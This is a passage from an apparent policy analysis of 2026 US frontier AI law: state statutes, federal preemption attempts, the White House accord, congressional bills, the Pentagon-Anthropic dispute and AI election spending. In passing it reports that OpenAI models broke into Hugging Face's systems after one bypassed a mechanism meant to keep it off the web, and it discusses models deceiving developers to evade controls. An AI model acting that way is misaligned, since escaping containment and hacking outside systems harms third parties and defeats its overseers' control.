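Illinois lawmakers then drew on both laws for SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The table compares the three laws, based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and published summaries of the Illinois law.

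| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use over 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Very similar |
| What they publish | A safety framework, reviewed yearly, and a report with each new model | The same | Safety practices and audit reports |
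| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with notice to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
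| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

The states reached this result without negotiating a compact. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, which gave all three the benefit of common rules, and Illinois then restored the audits that California had dropped. Coordinating this way depends on each legislature wanting roughly what the last one passed.

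Law firms' comparisons of the state laws understate some differences and overstate others. Morrison Foerster calls the safety frameworks required by California and New York identical. Both cover the same ten topics, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists monthly updates to whistleblowers and quarterly summaries for directors among the ways Illinois goes beyond California, but California's SB 53 already requires both.

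New York's most distinctive addition is a filing requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, renewing it every two years and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The office that receives the statements can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could tighten its rules without another vote in the legislature.

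### What the laws add to voluntary practice

The core requirements of all three laws match what the leading companies already did. The California and New York statutes both include a finding that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. These companies also published reports on the capabilities and limits of new models.

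California added a duty to report incidents to the state, quarterly summaries of the risks from models in internal use, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York adopted all of these except whistleblower protection, and added its disclosure statements. Illinois went furthest beyond voluntary practice by requiring annual audits, with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. But the developer still hires the auditor, so Karpf's comparison with Enron and Arthur Andersen applies too.

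The laws also make a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to hold back any model that fails a certain test, the state attorney general can sue if it releases one anyway. But the developer writes the framework, and if it never commits to holding models back, it doesn't break the laws by releasing them. It can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

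Even so, a public justification has some value. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could tempt labs to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". In the slowdown game, this kind of law lets each lab see what its rivals have committed to and when they weaken those commitments. It doesn't set a common limit, and its penalties are too small to make a lab keep an expensive promise.

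California and New York also define reportable incidents narrowly. Their definitions cover deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, they caused no known injury or billion-dollar loss, so the break-in would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws exempt deception during tests intended to elicit it. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the break-in, even though it alarmed the whole industry.

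### From the moratorium to the executive order

Republican leaders in Congress began trying to override state AI laws before any of the three laws existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the usual 60 votes. Senate rules restrict such bills to matters of money, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants.

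Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium but abandoned it a day later. She feared it would stop states from protecting children online and protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices, which Tennessee had outlawed in 2024. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator to vote against the amendment.

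Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain from voting for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. But a Republican revolt did bring it down. Senator Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected that it took away states' power to protect their residents. House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later that year, but gave up in early December after similar objections.

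Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The threat did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days later or Pritzker from signing SB 315 the following July. Other legislatures may have dropped bills because of it, but that is harder to detect.

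An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with a federal one or with the Constitution. It could argue that state AI laws burden commerce between states, since SB 53 is not limited to companies based in California. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other places.

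### Attempts since the order

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. The legislature rewrote the act before any court ruled, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

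The lawsuits may have hastened the change in Colorado, but they are a poor test of the administration's power because Polis already had doubts about the original act when he signed it. In 2025 he also favoured a federal pause on state AI laws, which most other Democrats opposed.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined the California Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft federal bill in June 2026. The bill would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, while the leading labs underwent audits twice a year. The audits may explain why a Democrat accepted preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes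 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would "impliedly" preempt state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission's argument succeeded against rules on what AI systems may output or decide, it would be harder to apply to a duty to publish a safety plan, because there are few federal rules that such a duty could conflict with.

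Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, threatened the three state laws more directly. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 315. On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in force.

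In late November, a year into the attempts to override state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling. By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress for the session beginning in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this result could bring a federal standard but that state laws will still vary. Trump can still veto Democrats' bills, and Democrats would need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate.

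### Whether the state laws are a patchwork

Companies and trade groups that favour preemption argue that a patchwork of state rules falls hardest on small firms, which cannot afford lawyers in every state. They also argue that the patchwork weakens the United States against China, whose developers answer to one national government. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from hiring software to chatbots for children, and a start-up selling nationwide could plausibly struggle to follow them all.

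The three frontier laws are a poor example of this problem because they apply only to companies that spend an enormous amount on computing power. In California and New York, a company that crosses the threshold but earns less than $500 million a year mainly has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations even objected that SB 53 left out small developers. They wrote that small firms can build risky models too, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is a reasonable criticism of the law as safety policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law crushes start-ups.

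Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about how far the laws diverge. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard", partly because of its 72-hour deadline. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the scope and substance of the three laws "very similar" apart from the audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) goes further, saying the states have created "essentially a national framework".

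The work a company must do to comply supports the second reading. It can publish one framework detailed enough for New York. If it reports every serious incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. It needs one audit a year, for Illinois. Filing with separate agencies and tracking changes in three legislatures still costs money, but no state forbids what another requires. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so large companies have good reason to follow the strictest version everywhere.

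The California and New York laws also allow each state to let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by complying with a federal rule that is at least as strict. Although California opposes federal efforts to override its own laws, SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

None of the three laws limits how fast a company may train models or which ones it may sell, so they could slow an American developer competing with China only through paperwork and audits. The argument about Chinese competition would have been stronger against SB 1047, because its ban on releasing dangerous models might have held back an American product while a Chinese rival sold a similar one.

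### Whether polarisation blocked the laws

The votes in the three states did not split much along party lines. New York's Senate passed the amended RAISE Act by 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Democrats held at most 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to the website anintent, which cites NBC News. Democrats held 40 Senate seats and 78 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for it.

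Bipartisan support is less clear in California. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, but the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a later analysis of the bill, shows that the Assembly added the duty to publish safety frameworks after that vote. The Senate passed the final text in September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so the vote may have split along party lines, but the totals don't prove it. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 Assembly members as voting yes, including at least two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez.

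These margins are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem, because Democrats controlled the governor's office and both chambers in all three states. They could have passed the laws without any Republican votes, and a Republican who expected to lose anyway gave up little by voting yes. A stronger test would be a frontier AI law in a state where the parties share power or Republicans control the government.

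But this record gives little support to the claim that polarisation blocks AI law. Democratic governors did more than Republican legislators to weaken the state bills. In Congress, the moratorium failed because Republicans disagreed with one another about children, artists and the rights of states. Polarisation probably matters more to what happens next. Neither party can pass a national standard alone, and a Democrat who trades state powers for federal audits risks the reception Trahan got in June. If the parties deadlock, the state laws stay in force.

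### Whether companies got what they wanted

Industry opponents of regulation had considerable success. SB 1047 failed, SB 53 lost its audit requirement and 90% of its maximum penalty, and New York's penalties fell by the same proportion. The California committee's statement that legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns is unusually direct evidence of influence. To count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, the changes would also have to go against the public interest. The removal of audits is the change most likely to meet that test, because Newsom's own experts had stressed independent evaluation.

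But the industry's record is mixed. The moratorium's supporters failed to secure it, though it would have been worth far more to them than any amendment to SB 53. California also passed SB 53 despite opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. Payments explain little about the industry's victories without evidence that the money changed a decision. Hochul and Newsom gave other reasons, and governors have an incentive to keep large employers happy whether or not those employers spend anything on lobbying.

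The industry was also divided. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt, while OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption. Anthropic backed SB 53 when most trade groups were fighting it or demanding changes. Both companies later supported SB 315, a state bill with mandatory audits, while trade groups raised concerns about liability and open-source developers, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

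Karpf's argument that Anthropic gains from rules it already follows also applies to the other leading labs here. They gave up little by supporting the rules, since no state has asked them to delay a model. Even the audits do not begin until 2028, so Congress has a year to replace them with something weaker or, under Trahan's latest plan, leave them in place.

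## Federal action on AI companies: an accord, three bills and a Pentagon dispute

By early December 2026 Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI, though legislators had drafted three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of these would also let it limit how fast models improve. In September President Trump got six AI companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company tried to limit what the military could do with its models.

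### The White House accord

Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Five chief executives signed: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. The accord's name follows an executive order of the same day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

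The text fills about a page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
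- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

Under the accord, no government agency checks compliance. Each company chooses its own auditor and need not publish the findings. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its controls. But either would have to point to a false statement, and a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that few companies would clearly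 be in breach.

The leading labs already had some of these layers, but these had not prevented the incidents that led to the accord. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An internal team is little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee could help because it lets staff and auditors go around the executives, but only if its members can offend the person in charge without risking their seats. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes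 and can replace any director.

The accord only loosely resembles Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, though Amodei later wrote that it "advocated similar steps". An auditor could satisfy the accord by visiting once a year to examine the controls, without a desk at the company, continuous access or the right to publish.

Several of the chief executives had called for slower development before they came to Washington, yet the accord does not limit its speed. It makes each company responsible for "its own technology", which does not address the problem that no lab wants to slow down alone. In the slowdown game, a lab would learn that its rivals had hired auditors but not whether they were racing. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies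 were "accepting responsibility".

The regular meetings could become a forum for a stronger agreement, but the president's approval does not exempt them from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and tolerated their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it.

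By early December the White House had made one part of the accord more definite. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a group called the SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. But such arrangements last only as long as a president wants them. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office. In June 2026 he issued an AI policy that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, partly welcomed, though Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

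Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. The signatories include the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

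### Three bills compared

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of these three proposals had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

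By 4 December three more detailed proposals had emerged. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
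| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |
| Limits on growth in capabilities | None | None | Regulator may impose them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |

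The FRONTIER Act is the mildest because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version applied to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses, with higher tiers for developers that spend heavily on AI, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk included a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property (bill text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

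The MONITOR Act would turn that kind of oversight into a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice. The government has asked OpenAI to limit one model's initial release to a small group. A licensing law would give both sides rules to follow and would outlast the administration.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November that proposed civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before they sold them. Testing before internal use matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies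 had not yet sold, and because companies use their newest models to build the next ones.

The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit what goes into a model, such as computing power, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

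A limit of this kind would overcome two of the obstacles to a voluntary slowdown. Each lab would know that the law bound its rivals too, and obeying it would not be collusion. CAISI would still have to decide what to measure, which Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about, but it would have its own evaluators inside the labs and could change the measure when companies learned to game it.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For instance, such a rule could have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI after the break-in. Trahan has put liability in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

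The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the 2026 rate that Cotra and colleagues estimated, it would drop by about 0.23 in those 18 months. That is almost four times the drop from 0.76, where OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities". The trend may not last, but the companies could easily develop the capabilities that the limits are meant to control before the limits took effect.

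### What each party would have to give up

The FRONTIER Act began as a trade between the parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to join him. Their July bill overrides less state law than their June draft. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from Obernolte's office.

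In November Trahan revised the bill so that stronger state laws would remain in force. The change probably made the bill more attractive to Democrats, but Obernolte, her Republican partner on the earlier version, has not formally joined the new one. The two are still talking.

Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act suggests that not every Republican will insist on preemption in return for a vote. She said the bill leaves room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The same concern for states' powers led Republican governors to oppose the 2025 moratorium. But she is only one member, and joining a draft is much less politically risky for a legislator than voting for a law her party's president opposes.

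In October Politico published a draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. The draft supports Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic prefers regulation that suits its business. The following month Amodei called publicly for embedded evaluators and speed limits. He may have changed his mind, responded to the criticism, or always wanted more than he thought Congress would pass.

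Anthropic circulated a draft bill, the most direct form of agenda-setting, but it seems to have had little effect. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three bills before Congress. Anthropic's draft was weaker than the July version, so legislators do not appear to have used it as their template.

### The bills' chances in the new Congress

All three bills will have to be reintroduced, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then decide which bills reach the floor in each chamber, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

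Trump has resisted new safety rules, so a law that limits the growth of capabilities is unlikely while he is president. A law requiring outside audits is more likely. He already backed audits by signing the accord, whose signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The large companies that signed would find it hard to object in principle, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 anyway. Some Republicans also see an electoral reason to act. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast, as Hashim and colleagues note.

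State law is the most likely sticking point. Republican leaders who agree to audits will probably ask for preemption in return, a trade that House Democrats rejected in June. With a majority, Democrats have even less reason to accept it, unless they fear that nothing else will pass. Their best opportunity may be a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. But Republicans could use the same bill to revive preemption, as they tried to in 2025.

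Even if the SAFE AI Act became law on the first day of the new Congress, its main provisions would not start until July 2028, about six months before Trump leaves office. Most of the work would therefore fall to the next administration, whose Commerce Secretary would decide whether to use the power to limit growth in capabilities.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The executive branch can put heavy pressure on a single company without a new law. In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

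In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the department exclude a supplier and keep its products out of other contractors' military work. It is normally meant to protect military systems from sabotage or spying, but the department applied it to an American company after a disagreement over contract terms.

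The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, a request appeals courts seldom grant. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

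The majority's reasoning could apply to other AI companies, because any lab that runs its models on its own systems, or keeps updating them, can influence how they behave. Developers need this ability to correct a dangerous fault or cut off someone who is misusing a model. If the government treats this ability as a threat, suppliers will have a reason to hand over models they can no longer control, which would make the models harder to keep safe.

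In this dispute the state had the upper hand over one AI company, although people who worry about concentrated corporate power often suggest that the largest AI companies now outweigh the state. Anthropic failed to get its conditions accepted and lost the designation case in September. Four days later Amodei was at the White House to sign Trump's accord. The government had also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, without a vote in Congress.

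But the government did Anthropic little commercial harm. It could withhold its own business but couldn't make private customers leave. The contract was worth at most about one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the dispute did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November.

The government could also turn to other suppliers, so it had little need to accept one company's conditions. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order in February, and said it contained similar safeguards. If every frontier company had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models.

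Competition law makes such a joint refusal risky. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI companies refusing to supply autonomous weapons would not be asking for more money, which might distinguish their case, but their lawyers would still advise caution. Rivalry between the labs therefore gives the state an advantage in dealing with each of them. It helps Congress much less in passing a rule that all of them oppose, because they can lawfully lobby against it together.

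The dispute also complicates the case for a strong regulator. The government used its power to remove a limit on how it could use AI, and the California court found that it had acted partly to punish speech. Under the MONITOR Act, officials in the same administration would decide whether Anthropic could release each new model. They could block a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased the president. A court might eventually reverse an improper block, but the appeals court took until late September to rule on a dispute that had begun by February. A model held back for that long might fall behind its rivals.

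### Private overseers instead of a regulator

Before the dispute, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposed an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and would be unwise for reasons of political economy. He points out that developers update their models almost weekly. Rules based on a fixed threshold of training computation also missed the first reasoning models, although these were plainly at the frontier. He therefore proposes overseeing companies as a whole, including their research practices and the models they use only internally.

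Under his scheme, the government would authorise and supervise several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would certify the developer if it met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) when customers misused their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. Developers that didn't join would remain subject to ordinary tort law.

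Competition between these bodies is central to Ball's argument. They could try different technical standards and ways of verifying compliance, and the government could compare the results. Competition should also limit regulatory capture, because a company that captured one private overseer would affect the rules only for that body's clients, rather than for the whole industry, as it could with a single national regulator. An administration would also find it harder to punish a company through several independent bodies than through one agency it controlled, though it could still pressure them by threatening to withdraw their authorisation.

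The obvious objection is that companies would choose the most lenient overseer. Suppose legal protection is worth $100 million to a lab. A strict overseer costs it $40 million in fees, safeguards and delays, and a lenient one costs $10 million. If both give the same protection, the lab chooses the lenient overseer because it gains $90 million instead of $60 million. The strict overseer must then relax its standards or lose its clients.

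Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom". His design lets the government revoke the authorisation of a body that ignores violations, and the body's clients then lose their protection. In the example, let *r* be the chance that the lenient overseer loses its authorisation before the lab needs protection. The lab's expected gain from choosing that overseer, in millions of dollars, is then 100(1 − *r*) − 10 = 90 − 100*r*. This is less than the $60 million that the strict overseer offers when *r* exceeds 0.3. A credible threat of revocation can therefore make labs prefer strict oversight.

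Credit ratings show how such a threat can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators recognised the agencies that rated mortgage securities, but the banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. The agencies competed for this business and gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. Regulators did not withdraw recognition from the main agencies, partly because the financial system relied on their ratings.

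AI overseers could be even more dependent on their clients, because there are so few frontier companies. If six companies shared three overseers, each overseer would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by offending one. A government might also hesitate to revoke an overseer's authorisation, because that would strip protection from some of the country's most important companies at once. Concentration in the industry therefore weakens the competition the scheme relies on. A public body could remove much of the problem by assigning the overseers, as it might assign embedded evaluators, but companies would no longer be free to choose their own.

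The protection also has to be worth more to a lab than the oversight costs. If courts rarely held developers responsible for what customers did, protection might be worth only $30 million in the example, and no lab would pay $40 million for strict oversight. Trahan's CLAIM Act could make Ball's bargain more attractive if it exposed developers to more claims over customers' actions. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, so it could coexist with the SAFE AI Act's liability for actions that models take by themselves.

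The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts already combine the two approaches, since independent organisations would verify developers' work but the government would hold the power to block a model. The White House accord also relies on private auditors, but it has neither incentive in Ball's proposal: a company gains no legal protection by hiring a strict auditor, and no public body can disqualify a lax one. To make the threat of disqualification credible, the government would need staff who could recognise a poor safety assessment, which would take much of the same expertise that a central regulator would need.

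## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Any law that replaces the companies' voluntary promises has to pass Congress. In the 2026 elections, people who had made fortunes from AI spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would win seats there. Two networks of super PACs did most of this spending. Leading the Future wanted light regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic backs, wanted stronger safeguards. A few smaller groups campaigned against the industry's allies and its election spending.

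### The donors and what they wanted

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports a single set of national rules that would override state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

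The Brockmans gave only half of the $50 million that Leading the Future had announced. In June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it. Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000, less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given, for a rival super PAC.

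Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter its influence. It argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that frontier companies need binding rules soon, and that both parties have to support them. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million himself, and Anthropic researchers gave to the network's super PACs. The condition on Anthropic's gift may matter less than it seems to, because a network with $40 million for policy work can save its unrestricted donations for campaigns.

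Both networks have a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through Defending Our Values. A Republican candidate's supporters therefore don't see advertisements under a name they know from Democratic campaigns.

Gage calls the smaller groups "AI Populists". They care less about the technology than about who controls it, and they want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who benefits from it. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that the OpenAI employees chose, also draws on the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together has leaders from Democratic politics, including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

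### New York's 12th District

The most expensive contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary in effect chose its member of Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and other AI-focused groups brought the total on his side to nearly $19 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

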